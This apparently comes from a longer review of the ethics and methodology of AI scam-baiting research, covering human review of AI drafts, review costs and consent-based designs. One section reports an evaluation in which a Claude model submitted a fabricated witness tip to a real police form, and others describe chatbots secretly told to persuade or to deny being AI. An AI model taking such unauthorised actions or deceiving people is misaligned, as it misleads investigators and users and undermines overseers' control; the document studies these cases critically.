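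Researchers who review messages from their own experiment have a conflict of interest. In Zurich the researchers reviewed the comments themselves, and under their plan, rejecting a comment meant excluding the whole post from the data. Scam studies have a similar conflict, since every conversation a reviewer ends is one fewer to analyse. A team could reduce this conflict by giving some of the drafts to someone who gains nothing from the results, such as a former scam-compound worker or a forum moderator. That person should be able to report a problem with the whole study directly to the ethics board.

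### How well people catch errors in AI drafts

A reviewer with good criteria still has to notice the problem. The most relevant experiments come from medicine, where doctors increasingly approve AI-written replies to patients. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care doctors to answer patients in a simulated messaging system that supplied AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty draft unchanged.

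The sample was small, with only twenty doctors. They may have read less carefully than they would at work, because nobody gets hurt in a simulation, but they may equally have read more carefully because they knew they were in a study. Either way, they were trained, knew the subject, and had the error in front of them.

A draft also influences people who do edit it. In *The Effect of Using a Large Language Model to Respond to Patient Messages* (2024), Shan Chen, Danielle Bitterman and colleagues had radiation oncologists answer questions from simulated cancer patients, with and without drafts by GPT-4. The doctors judged that about 7% of the drafts could have caused severe harm if sent unedited. Their final replies were more similar to the model's when they worked from a draft than when they wrote alone. A reviewer who corrects the second sentence of Carol's message may therefore keep an approach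 they would never have chosen.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Training doesn't reliably remove it. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave diagnostic cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Half of the doctors saw language model advice that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

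Reviewing scam conversations is easier in one respect, because recognising an insult takes no medical training, so the two-thirds figure can't be used to estimate how much LURE's or CHATTERBOX's reviewers missed. But the difficult cases in these studies are more like the errors the doctors missed. A promise to buy, or a warm reply to a person who is becoming too attached, seems fine unless the reviewer stops to think about it.

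Boredom is likely to make this worse. Nearly all of Carol's drafts will be remarks about the weather, lunch or the dog. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target object. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A good model may write harmful drafts even less often than that.

A research team could help keep reviewers alert, and measure how many problems they miss, by mixing prepared harmful drafts into their queue. Any of these drafts that a reviewer approved would be blocked automatically. Airport security uses a similar method, projecting pictures of fake weapons into scans of real luggage. The prepared drafts should include subtle problems as well as insults, and reviewers should know that such tests will happen, but not when.

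### A police tip that nobody read

In July 2026 an AI model wrote to a police force during an automated test, apparently without any human reading the message first. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and included a Philadelphia police tip form. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It added that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

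According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on the company's report, the page did not describe a perpetrator. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

The tip involved an invented witness and a live police website, and it could have harmed real people, including the victim's family and anyone investigators came to suspect, even though this was not a study of people and nobody had meant to contact the police. It did no harm because the website's spam filter, which Anthropic didn't control, kept it from reaching investigators.

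The model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Anthropic says these instructions "did not rule out form submissions." Whoever wrote them seems to have been thinking about damage to websites and accounts, which a false statement to a detective doesn't cause. Lists of prohibited actions for scam studies can easily have similar gaps.

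Instructing a model not to submit forms may not be enough. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. A technical block on submitting forms would be more dependable than an instruction, and cheaper than paying someone to read every form.

A human reviewer would almost certainly have stopped the tip, a fabricated witness statement in a murder case, before it was sent. The reviewer wouldn't have needed to know who would receive it or what would happen next to see that it was unacceptable. Pre-send review works best for messages like this.

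Nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip for 72 days. The company found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October by their account, or on 8 October according to a note in the company's own report. The police called the delay unacceptable. A team that decides not to read messages before they are sent can still read its logs every evening. Doing so would have let Anthropic withdraw this tip the next day.

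Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. The company believes the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That may be right, and it matters for understanding the model, but an investigator who followed up the tip would have wasted the same amount of time whatever the model intended.

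*Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off internet access for all of its evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic has also built monitoring tools that, in testing, blocked every incident it had described. This is a reasonable first test, but the designers knew about those incidents, so incidents they haven't seen would be a better test.

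Researchers running a scam study have to connect their system to the internet, since the study's purpose is to reach people there. But they can first test the system on consenting volunteers or recorded conversations, and connect it to a live channel only once its checks perform well.

### Counting what review prevents

In describing their safeguards, neither Yao and colleagues nor Spokoyny and colleagues say how many messages their reviewers stopped because they would have harmed someone. Siadati and colleagues report how often operators accepted the model's messages, but an operator may reject a draft because it is dull or repetitive rather than harmful. Without a count of harmful drafts, nobody knows how much harm, if any, review prevented in these studies.

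CHATTERBOX's personas sent 10,480 messages. The table shows how widely the results of reviewing every one of that many drafts before sending could vary under different assumptions. The higher miss rate is roughly what Biro and colleagues found among doctors, and all the other assumptions are invented for illustration.

| Share of drafts that are harmful | Harmful drafts in 10,480 | Stopped if reviewers miss 10% | Stopped if reviewers miss two-thirds |
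| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 in 200 | 52 | 47 | 17 |
| 1 in 50 | 210 | 189 | 70 |

Reviewers checking a well-behaved model read more than ten thousand messages to stop a handful, while tired reviewers checking a worse model stop 70 harmful messages and let 140 through. An ethics board should care which kind of study it is approving, but it can't distinguish them from the phrase "a human reviews every message."

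With little extra work, researchers could have reviewers record why they changed or rejected each draft, choosing from harm to the recipient, harm to a third party, risk of exposing the persona, and poor style. The team would report the total for each reason and the number of drafts read. A few anonymised examples would let readers judge whether they agree with the reviewers about what counts as harm.

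A count of stopped messages leaves out the harmful ones that reviewers missed. To estimate how many were missed, two people could read the same drafts separately. Suppose one flags 12 as harmful, the other flags 10, and 8 drafts appear on both lists. If they work independently and every harmful draft is equally easy to spot, the estimated total of harmful drafts is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they found 14, so they probably missed about one. In practice, both will tend to overlook the same subtle problems, which makes the true total higher than the estimate. Planted drafts help here because the team knows exactly how many there are.

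If nobody flags anything, the team should be cautious about concluding that the model is safe. The reviewers may have stopped paying attention, or the criteria may not cover the harms that occurred. The Zurich researchers could have reported a very low rejection rate while posting the same comments on Reddit.

Yao and colleagues deleted their data, so nobody can now count the review decisions unless the team kept a separate tally. A tally of decisions and reasons identifies no one, so a team can keep it after deleting the conversations.

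## Calculating the cost in scale and validity

Yao and colleagues say that reading every message kept LURE small, but the reading alone can't have taken long. At the median of three rounds each, LURE's 53 conversations come to 159 messages. A reviewer who spent one minute on each message, enough to read the draft and the last few replies but not to rewrite much, would finish in under three hours.

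The table repeats this calculation for larger systems. Lacsina's *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time* reports that Apate, an Australian company whose bots answer scam calls and messages, claims 2.5 million conversations. The table assumes ten bot messages in each.

| System | AI-written messages | Reading time at one minute each | Spread over the deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LURE | 159 | 2.7 hours | Length not reported |
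| Company-run email system | 9,477 | 158 hours | About 1 hour a day for 154 days |
| CHATTERBOX | 10,480 | 175 hours | About 3.5 hours a day for seven weeks |
| Apate | 25 million | 417,000 hours | About 230 person-years of 1,800 hours |

A university could pay for any of these except the last. For CHATTERBOX, full review would cost about $87 a day at a hypothetical wage of $25 an hour. That is more than forty times what the model cost, which helps explain why its designers wanted checkpoints instead. The true cost would be higher, because a reviewer would also have to read the counterparts' 21,096 messages, adding another 88 hours at 15 seconds each.

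Reviewers also have to be available when a message needs approval. In the email system that Siadati and colleagues evaluated, scammers took a median of 3.3 hours to reply and the personas took 10.7 hours on average, so an operator could approve a day's drafts in one sitting without any scammer finding the pace odd. Chat leaves less time for review, since a seller on Telegram may answer within minutes and expect the customer to do the same. If each of LURE's 53 conversations kept a reviewer waiting at a screen for an hour, reviewers would spend twenty times as long waiting as reading.

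### Why LURE stayed near 50 conversations

LURE wrote to all 120 accounts its search found, so the figure of 53 may simply be the number of active sellers among them rather than a limit anyone set.

The supply of sellers probably limited the study's size more than reading time did. To reach 500 active sellers at the same rate, the team would have needed about 1,130 accounts, while the reading would have grown only to 25 hours. People also had to judge borderline channels. In the conversations, 41.9% of the payment details arrived inside images, and somebody may have had to check the software's reading of them.

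The researchers' worry about harming sellers is a good reason to start with 50 conversations and check the results carefully before continuing, but a weaker reason to stop there if the results look fine. A team that blames review for a small sample should report how many hours its reviewers worked, including time spent waiting, so that the next team can plan for it.

### Phone calls are too fast to review

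Apate's founder, Dali Kaafar, said in Marketplace's *How AI chatbots are turning the tables on scammers* (2025) that the company's voice bots have about 300 milliseconds to reply, because that is how quickly people expect an answer in conversation. That is too short for anyone to read and judge a sentence before the bot says it. A person could listen to the call and cut it off, or check the recording later, but only after the caller has heard the words.

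Even for text, reading every message at this scale would defeat the purpose. Apate claims to have wasted 17 years of scammers' time, or about 149,000 hours. On the assumptions in the table, reviewers would spend nearly three hours reading for every hour the scammers lost. The assumed ten messages per conversation may be too high, since 17 years spread over 2.5 million conversations is only 3.6 minutes each. At three messages each, reading them would still take 125,000 hours.

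The phone calls seem to be shorter still. *Apate.ai use case* (2025), from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, reports more than 280,000 calls diverted from one Australian network and more than 100 days of scammers' time wasted, which is about half a minute per call. Kaafar told Marketplace that conversations very often last 20 minutes or more. Both can be true if most callers hang up almost at once and a few talk for a long time. Reviewers who can't listen to every call should therefore take a random sample and then add more of the long calls, where a bot has had more time to say something harmful.

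The short average also matters for the claimed benefit. *Disrupting scammers with an army of AI bots*, a case study from the government grant programme Australia's Economic Accelerator, reports that 600 hours of scammers' time are diverted each month. Kaafar estimates that this prevents over $1.7 million in losses, based on an average loss of $2,365 per scam. The estimate holds only if every 50 minutes of diverted time prevents one average loss. That might be plausible for one 50-minute call with a scammer who would otherwise have been talking to a pensioner, but I find it hard to believe for a hundred half-minute calls.

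GSMA also lists a scam detection accuracy of 98% without explaining what the percentage measures. If it meant that 2% of the 280,000 diverted calls came from innocent callers, that would be 5,600 calls. One might be from a clinic with a test result, and the bot would have wasted the clinic's time while the patient missed the call. The network, TPG, has since diverted nearly 590,000 calls.

### What 53 conversations can show

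Thirty of LURE's 53 sellers (56.6%) gave a way to pay. If the 53 were a random sample of such sellers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 43% to 69%, so we can't tell from this study whether most sellers would do the same.

The choice of denominator affects the rate even more than chance does. Yao and colleagues count the 15 sellers who never replied, although they say these can be left out when judging whether anyone spotted the bot. Without them, the rate is 30 of 38, or 79%. If the denominator is all 120 accounts the system wrote to, the rate is 25%. The 79% rate is more useful for judging how well the model talks, and the 25% rate for estimating how many strangers the system has to message to find one payment account.

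The interval may also be too narrow. Some accounts belonged to what the researchers call platforms, which they recognised by the pictures of several different people. If one platform ran five of the accounts, we learn little more from those five conversations than from one.

Comparing two percentages takes far more conversations than estimating one. If the team had split its 53 sellers between two versions of the prompt, it could have reliably detected only a difference of nearly 40 percentage points or more. Detecting a rise from 57% to 67% would take about 370 sellers per version.

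People can also easily end up explaining noise when samples are small. Among the 62 payment methods that sellers disclosed, USDT led WeChat by 15 to 14. The team had only one price for calls of 25 to 29 minutes and one for each of two longer bands, so prices within a band couldn't vary, yet it suggested that the lack of variation might reflect standardised pricing.

The 56.6% also doesn't measure whether the bot went unnoticed, and more conversations would not fix that. Yao and colleagues count a disclosed payment method as a win in the imitation game, but a seller who suspects a bot loses nothing by sending a QR code and might still get paid. In one conversation, the first replies came from a Telegram account openly labelled as a bot, which explained how to order and pay. It would send the same instructions to anyone. The eight conversations that ended early don't prove that a seller had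 recognised a machine, either. To find out how often people do, researchers would need to ask judges who have agreed to take part, or at least count how often sellers accuse the bot of being one.

### Did editing improve the email system?

Siadati and colleagues had a much larger sample, and the company's records allow a comparison that LURE's don't. Ten personas wrote to 2,638 scam addresses using a ChatGPT-based model. For 120 days, a human had to approve each message but sent it unedited. For another 34 days, the human could also edit it. Because a human approved the messages in both periods, the study can suggest what editing added but can't show what a system without review would have done.

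The table gives the results. The counts of accounts disclosed in each period follow from the published percentages.

| | No editing (120 days) | Editing allowed (34 days) | Both periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addresses written to | 1,865 | 773 | 2,638 |
| Addresses that replied | 891 | 394 | 1,285 |
| Disclosed a mule account | 332 | 134 | 466 |
| Disclosure rate, all addresses | 17.8% | 17.3% | 17.7% |
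| Disclosure rate among those that replied, as reported | 30.9% | 34.0% | 31.7% |
| Disclosure rate among those that replied, recalculated | 37.3% | 34.0% | 36.3% |

The researchers conclude that human oversight gives a small but measurable improvement in disclosure. They base this on reported disclosure rates, among scammers who replied, of 34.0% with oversight and 30.9% without. However, dividing the paper's own count of disclosures by its count of replies gives a higher rate without oversight.

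The discrepancy seems to come from 183 addresses. The reported overall rate fits a total of 1,468, which is the 2,638 addresses minus the 1,170 that the researchers say never responded. But only 1,285 replied, so 183 addresses are in neither group. All three reported rates can be reproduced if those 183 are counted as having replied during the period without editing, which lowers only that period's rate. There may be an explanation, but the researchers don't give one. Elsewhere they count 509 successful conversations instead of 466, and in another analysis only 33.

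The recalculated figures don't show that editing reduced the number of scammers who disclosed an account, either. The gap of 3.3 percentage points has a 95% interval from about 9 points worse with editing to 2 points better. Across all addresses, the interval runs from nearly 4 points worse to nearly 3 points better, so editing may have made no difference.

Nobody randomly assigned the conversations, so even a clear gap would have been hard to interpret. The scammers could have differed between the two periods, and the company kept changing its prompts over the five months. Replies to the first message are a useful check on this, because operators couldn't edit that message in either period. The share of scammers who replied to it was still 3.2 points higher in the editing period. Siadati and colleagues say this difference is perhaps random, and I see no reason to disagree, but chance would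 also explain every difference in disclosure in the table.

Disclosures appeared faster with editing, taking 3.8 days on average in the editing period and 8.9 days in the other. The median was 3.2 days in the editing period and 3.3 days overall, so typical disclosures were about equally fast and the difference in averages comes from the slow ones. Without editing, a tenth of disclosures took more than 25.3 days, and a 34-day period can capture one that slow only if the conversation begins in the first nine days. A short period therefore misses some slow disclosures, which makes disclosure look faster and may also lower the disclosure rate.

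The number it lost is uncertain. The researchers report a 126.8-day gap between replies in one conversation from the editing period, but that period lasted only 34 days. The company may have kept recording some conversations after the period ended. A fair comparison would follow every conversation for the same number of days.

The share of drafts that operators left unedited is also uncertain. Siadati and colleagues report that 1,905 of 2,760 drafts, or 69%, went out unedited. But according to their breakdown by size of edit, operators changed about 58% of the drafts, which would leave 42% unedited. They also give unedited shares of 51.5% in successful conversations and 33.2% in unsuccessful ones, so the overall share can't be higher than 51.5%. The 69% may also include the 773 opening messages, which nobody could edit. If so, the unedited share of the remaining drafts is 57%.

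### How safeguards change what a study measures

When a human edits a model's messages, the results reflect both the model and the editor. Pitumpe and Rahmati monitored all their AI-written conversations, and a human stepped in when the model's replies might look suspicious or artificial. This matters little in a study of job scams, because the scammer's requests are real whether a human or a model wrote the question. It would badly distort a study of whether scammers can recognise a machine, because the human removes the replies that would have given it away.

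Choosing between drafts has the same effect without any editing. Suppose one draft in five sounds artificial, and the reviewer picks the best of four. If the drafts are independent, all four will sound artificial only once in 625 times. CHATTERBOX's reviewers could choose among several drafts, so a scammer who received a chosen draft wasn't reacting to the model's ordinary output.

Review also slows the persona's replies, which matters because many of these studies measure success in days. The email system's 139-day conversation contained only 20 messages. A persona that takes a week to answer will score well on duration while using little of the scammer's time. The number of messages the scammer had to write is a better measure of lost time. Delays can also affect the measured time to disclosure. In the email system, disclosure took about ten messages on average. If the personas wrote five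 of those and waited 10.7 hours before each, their delays accounted for about two of the 7.4 days.

Slower answers could also change how scammers behave. Siadati and colleagues found only a very weak correlation (0.083) between the two sides' reply times, which is mildly reassuring for email but isn't evidence about phone calls or chat.

Waiting for strangers to write first, as CHATTERBOX mostly did, determines which scams a study can observe. Spokoyny and colleagues chose to leave out urgent scams, such as fake tax debts, and worked only in English on two social networks, so their low figure for urgency should not be generalized to all scams. The rule of ending doubtful conversations narrows the sample further, since it could remove a scammer with an unfamiliar approach along with the widower. The remaining conversations will tend to confirm what the reviewers already thought a scam looked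 like.

Stopping a conversation early prevents researchers from seeing what would have come later. CHATTERBOX reports a median of 74 messages before a cryptocurrency address appeared, but this may understate how much is lost because it covers only conversations in which one did appear. Those that ended earlier might have produced an address at message 90 or never. Survival analysis can account for these conversations by treating them as unfinished instead of dropping them. It works badly if reviewers stopped the conversations that were developing in unusual ways, so the log should record who ended each one and why.

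A stopping rule can even create a finding. LURE ended each conversation once the seller gave a way to pay, so a seller who planned to demand more money later had no chance to do so. Yao and colleagues observed that no conversation went beyond five rounds, and concluded that most of these scams happen within five rounds and that early detection is therefore vital.

Something similar may explain why Siadati and colleagues advise keeping scammers talking for as long as possible. They found that successful conversations averaged 23.4 messages and unsuccessful ones 6.9. But scammers disclosed the mule account after about ten messages, so more than half of a successful conversation came after the disclosure. The disclosure must have caused some of the extra length, since a scammer who has just sent bank details will write again to ask where the money is.

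If the company had stopped each conversation at the first disclosure, it would have avoided about 6,000 messages, a third of the total. Around half of those came from personas, so reviewers would have saved about 50 of their 158 hours. The company would have missed any second account that a scammer offered later. In a study that needs only one account per scammer, this limit would both protect the counterpart and reduce review time.

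### Measuring the reviewer's effect

A log of drafts and review decisions can also help separate the model's performance from the reviewer's. To do so, it should record how long each message waited, and the team should report these delays along with the rate of blocked messages.

Analysing only the unedited conversations in such a log would make the model look too good. Reviewers edit when a conversation is going badly, so the conversations they leave alone are the easy ones.

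Randomly assigning the editing avoids this problem. A safe version would include only confirmed scammers, such as those who have asked for money but not yet said where to send it. In one group, the reviewer may block a harmful draft or end the conversation, but otherwise sends the model's words unchanged. In the other, the reviewer may also improve the wording. Both groups have the same protection against harm, and the study measures only the effect of the editing.

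Researchers should assign whole conversations to each group, because one edited message can change every later reply. Both groups should run in the same weeks with the same reviewers, and each conversation should allow the same number of days for the scammer to disclose an account. If 36% of scammers disclose an account when messages are not edited, the researchers would need about 380 conversations per group to detect a rise to 46%. The company had enough replies for that, but not for the almost 1,500 conversations per group needed to detect a rise to only 41%.

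The result would apply only to confirmed scammers. That limit seems acceptable, since nobody should test whether less careful wording upsets the widower.

### When reviewers can read less

After reading a few hundred drafts and finding none harmful, a team will want to stop reading them all. If n is the number of drafts read, the upper 95% limit on the share that is harmful is about 3/n, as it is for innocent counterparts. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a share p of drafts is harmful and the drafts are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful drafts among n is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

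If LURE's reviewers had found nothing harmful in 159 drafts, the true rate could still be near 1.9%, or about 190 harmful messages in the next 10,000. If the email system's operators had found nothing harmful in 9,477, the upper limit would be about 0.03%. At Apate's assumed 25 million messages, that rate would still allow almost 8,000 harmful ones.

A team that wants to expect no more than one harmful message among its next 10,000 unread ones must first read 30,000 drafts without finding a harmful one, which is three for every message it later sends unread. So for serious harms, such as a message that gets a captive beaten, no single study of this kind will be able to justify sending messages unread based on its own record alone. Mild harms require far fewer drafts. If the team would tolerate one rude remark to a confirmed scammer in every 500 messages, 1,500 clean drafts are enough, and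 reading them takes 25 hours.

These figures hold only if reviewers notice every harmful draft. If they catch only a third of the harmful drafts planted to test them, the limit triples, to about 5.7% for 159 drafts and 0.1% for 9,477.

Drafts within a conversation aren't independent. A model that misjudges a lonely person will probably do so repeatedly in the same conversation, so it is safer to count conversations as well as drafts. Even with no harmful draft in LURE's 38 answered conversations, the true share of conversations containing one could be nearly 8%. Repetition weakens the evidence further. The email personas kept asking for "the bank account details", and more requests of this kind show very little about what the model would write to someone who mentioned suicide.

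A clean record is also evidence only about the system that produced it. CHATTERBOX switched language models halfway through its deployment, and the count should restart at zero after a change like that or a new prompt. The stage of the conversation matters too, because ten harmless greetings don't show that later messages will be harmless. Carol may write safely about dogs and still write something reckless when the stranger asks about her savings.

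A workable rule would set a tolerable rate for each kind of harm before the study starts and relax review only for the kind of message the record covers. Reviewers would still read every message that involves money, photographs, a change of platform, or any sign of a child or a captive, along with a random tenth of the rest. In a deployment the size of CHATTERBOX, that tenth would be at most 1,048 messages and take about 17 hours to read. If reviewers found nothing harmful in it, the rate of harm among the unread messages would probably be below 0.3%. A single harmful message would raise the upper limit on that rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of messages sampled, and the team should then return to reading everything until it knows why the model wrote that message.

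## Choosing a design in which participants consent

A research team needs stopping rules and hours of message review largely because the people it talks to never agreed to be in a study. It should therefore first check whether it could answer its question with people who consent.

The researchers who run Carol might want to know whether the model ever writes anything cruel, whether people believe Carol is human, how scammers get from small talk to cryptocurrency, and which payment accounts scammers are using this month. Only the last question clearly needs new contact with scammers. Researchers can answer much of the first by testing the model without involving anyone, and they can answer the second with volunteers. Past conversations between scammers and real victims may answer the third. The practicability condition of the U.S. waiver test also favours these alternatives.

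A study with consent can still involve deception. In what is often called authorised deception, people agree to take part knowing that the researchers are withholding information. They are still misled, but they know who is running the study and can leave it.

### The seven-day WhatsApp trial

Gressel and colleagues interviewed scam insiders and also tested whether an AI system could win the kind of trust that romance-baiting depends on. They recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university and its networks, four for a pilot and 32 for the main trial. Ten of the 32 withdrew for lack of time or interest, leaving 22 to analyse.

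The volunteers agreed to join a study of how people form relationships online. They would exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They consented to the logging and anonymised analysis of their chats, and they understood that the researchers could not disclose everything in advance. They did not know that one partner was a language model instructed to deny being an AI. The stated purpose also concealed that both partners followed an agenda based on scam playbooks.

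The ethics board approved the deception under minimal-risk criteria. The researchers argued that people messaging online are often unsure who they are talking to, that disclosure would have invalidated the study, and that no honest design was feasible.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The model's software added typos and delays, and sent a friendly message when a chat went quiet. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 10 of 22 volunteers (46%), and the humans persuaded 4 of 22 (18%). The volunteers also gave the model higher trust scores, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007).

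The compliance result is weaker than the trust result. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app itself. The same 22 people received both requests, and in an exact test for paired answers, the gap is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's. The volunteers also knew that researchers had arranged the conversations and may have assumed that any app a partner suggested was safe, so the result does not show that nearly half the public would do what a stranger asks.

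The researchers screened volunteers for acute distress before the trial. During the trial, software scanned messages in both directions for words that suggested anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a research assistant read the chats twice a day. If a case was moderately worrying, the team would pause both chats and phone the volunteer the same day to offer them the chance to withdraw. If a case was severe, the team would end the session and refer the volunteer to campus counselling. The staff rehearsed a severe case beforehand, but no volunteer needed either response.

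No human approved the model's messages before they went out, so the volunteers had weaker protection than pre-send review would have given them. But the team could phone them, whereas researchers deceiving the widower can't call him to ask how he is coping with Carol.

When the week ended, a scripted message told the volunteers that one partner had been an AI designed to build trust and explained why the researchers had hidden this. The volunteers could have their data deleted. The researchers asked them to guess which partner was the AI before revealing it, and 20 of the 22 guessed correctly. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, but some volunteers may have had suspicions earlier and kept chatting because the study required it. The ten people who withdrew had probably talked to the model too, but the paper doesn't say whether they received the same explanation.

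The trial lasted only a week because the researchers wanted to limit emotional attachment. Real romance scams often last months, so the trial can't show whether the model could have kept up its persona that long.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The Zurich researchers said that disclosing the AI would have made their persuasion experiment on Reddit unfeasible. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied hidden persuasion without entering a community whose members did not know they were being studied. They built a chatbot with the usual features of ChatGPT and emailed invitations to registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Those who joined used the chatbot for four weeks to become familiar with it before the main experiment began.

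The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For 1,422 of them, the researchers confidentially instructed the chatbot to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other 1,738 used the chatbot without that instruction, and 632 of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

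Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have changed 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%. The 95% interval for the 1% estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the hidden persuasion might have changed no votes.

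One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers had added suggested topics and an economics story to the app to create more openings.

All participants gave informed consent before the first survey. The researchers told them how long the study would last, what it paid, and that they might encounter persuasive information. The listed disclosures don't include the topic or the secret instruction. The review boards at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt. Software alerted the team to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so that someone could respond. The ethics statement doesn't mention a debriefing.

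An earlier test on the same people makes that omission more serious. For nine days in July, the chatbot argued to some participants that social media is good for mental health. The researchers instructed it not to volunteer any harms and to steer web searches towards favourable evidence, though they sensibly also told it to drop the argument if someone seemed distressed. These participants' opinions differed from those of people who got a balanced account by 0.17 standard deviations that week and by 0.10 three weeks later. The difference had almost disappeared after nine weeks, but in the meantime a parent could have relied on one-sided advice about a child's phone. A warning about "persuasive information" hardly prepares people for that. The researchers had everyone's email address, so they could easily have sent an explanation.

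Consent also improved the evidence. Velez and colleagues could ask participants for their opinions before and after, including those whose minds didn't change, and compare them with a control group. The Zurich team depended on Reddit users announcing that a comment had changed their view.

The two studies don't answer quite the same question, because the American participants knew they were using a chatbot and the Reddit users thought they were reading a person. A study of volunteers in a private forum, warned that some members might be artificial, would come closer to the Reddit users' situation. Velez and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, which could have put them on their guard. Researchers usually assert how much disclosure affects results without evidence, but they could measure it by randomly giving some participants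 a vaguer warning and others a more specific one.

### Volunteers who play the scammer

In the Puppeteer study, Charnsethikul and colleagues paid people $3 on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, to pose as scammers and try to get a victim's address, phone number and credit card details. Some claimed to be from Amazon customer service and others offered a gift card. The participants consented to the study, but the researchers didn't tell them that the "victim" was a program. A member of the team watched each conversation and reminded participants to follow the instructions.

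The program either ran GPT-3.5 with a fixed prompt or used Puppeteer, which tracks the conversation and tells the model when to chat and when to ask for information. Each version talked to 22 people in each scam. In the Amazon scam, 16 people thought Puppeteer was human and 12 thought plain GPT-3.5 was. In the gift card scam, the numbers were 14 and 8. The researchers say Puppeteer did better on every measure, but in the Amazon scam it obtained 8 phone numbers and GPT-3.5 obtained 9. With groups this small, they ran no statistical tests, and a gap of four people could easily be chance.

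The review board judged this study exempt as well. The paper describes no debriefing, though the final survey asked participants whether they had talked to a human or a bot, which must have suggested to some of them that it could have been a bot.

The researchers concede that "real scammers may not behave like our volunteers" and say that testing real ones would be very difficult. They also say they know of no academic study that used real scammers, although Park and colleagues had done so in 2013.

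The role-play is least realistic in measuring how much information the program obtained. The volunteers' addresses came from profiles that the researchers had written, so volunteers lost nothing by revealing one. A real scammer has good reason to hide an address, but wants the victim to have the number of a payment account. A better role-play would pay volunteers a bonus for each detail they obtained, deduct money for each one they revealed, and reward them for correctly spotting a bot. Former scammers could also take part if they are safe and free to refuse, though researchers shouldn't ask trafficking survivors to re-enact scams they were forced to carry out.

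Using volunteers instead of real scammers lets researchers ask participants whether they thought the victim was human. Asking a scammer that question would reveal that the persona was fake.

### Simulations without people

Basta and colleagues simulated their phone scams to avoid harming vulnerable people or facing the ethical complications of engaging real scammers, but they still obtained ethics approval. The simulated scammer won 41% of the games when DeepSeek played both parts and 88% when Mixtral did. The simulation does not show which rate is closer to a real scammer's.

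For ethical and legal reasons, the researchers also could not obtain data on how real scammers make decisions, so they wrote their own formula for what a scammer gains from each piece of information and loses by spending time. The simulated scammers mostly hung up when the formula predicted a loss, which the researchers treat as partial validation. But the models had been shown the formula's scores, so they may only have been responding to those scores. The researchers accept that tests with human scammers would make the work more realistic.

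Simulation is much better suited to the question in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, which was whether a model will run a scam when asked. That question is about the models' willingness, so no person had to take part. Ten models each played a seller who offers free furniture but wants a delivery fee in advance. The simulated buyer paid in 61% of the 1,200 conversations, although one model always refused to play the seller.

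The same paper warns against comparing its payment rates with those of human buyers, because the simulated buyers were designed to be persuadable. In one conversation, the seller dropped its role and warned the buyer not to send money. The buyer, played by the same model, mistook the warning for an attempt to hijack its instructions, which a human buyer is unlikely to do, and paid.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, testing eight models in English and Chinese to study risks that single-message tests miss. Such simulations are an easy way to find faults before a system contacts anyone. The team knows it has a problem if Carol agrees to buy something in a simulation, but if she never does, that is only weak evidence about what she would write to real people, whose messages are less predictable.

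### Conversations that have already happened

Many scam victims still have the messages scammers sent them. Gressel and colleagues obtained some of these messages from victims they interviewed, and other researchers could ask victims to donate whole conversations. The scammers don't consent to this either, but the researchers deceive nobody and don't prolong the conversations.

Donated conversations can also show what a scammer does after receiving money, which researchers can't observe when their persona never pays. The victim's records may show the first small payout, the larger deposit and the invented fees. But victims who are ashamed may not come forward, and others will have deleted their records. The archive will also contain fewer conversations with people who recognised the scam early.

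Existing collections can also answer questions about scammers' tactics. *AI-in-the-Loop* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues) cites several analyses of recorded scambaiting that identified scammers' persuasive strategies without new contact with scammers. These recordings cover a limited range of scams because scambaiters prefer entertaining ones.

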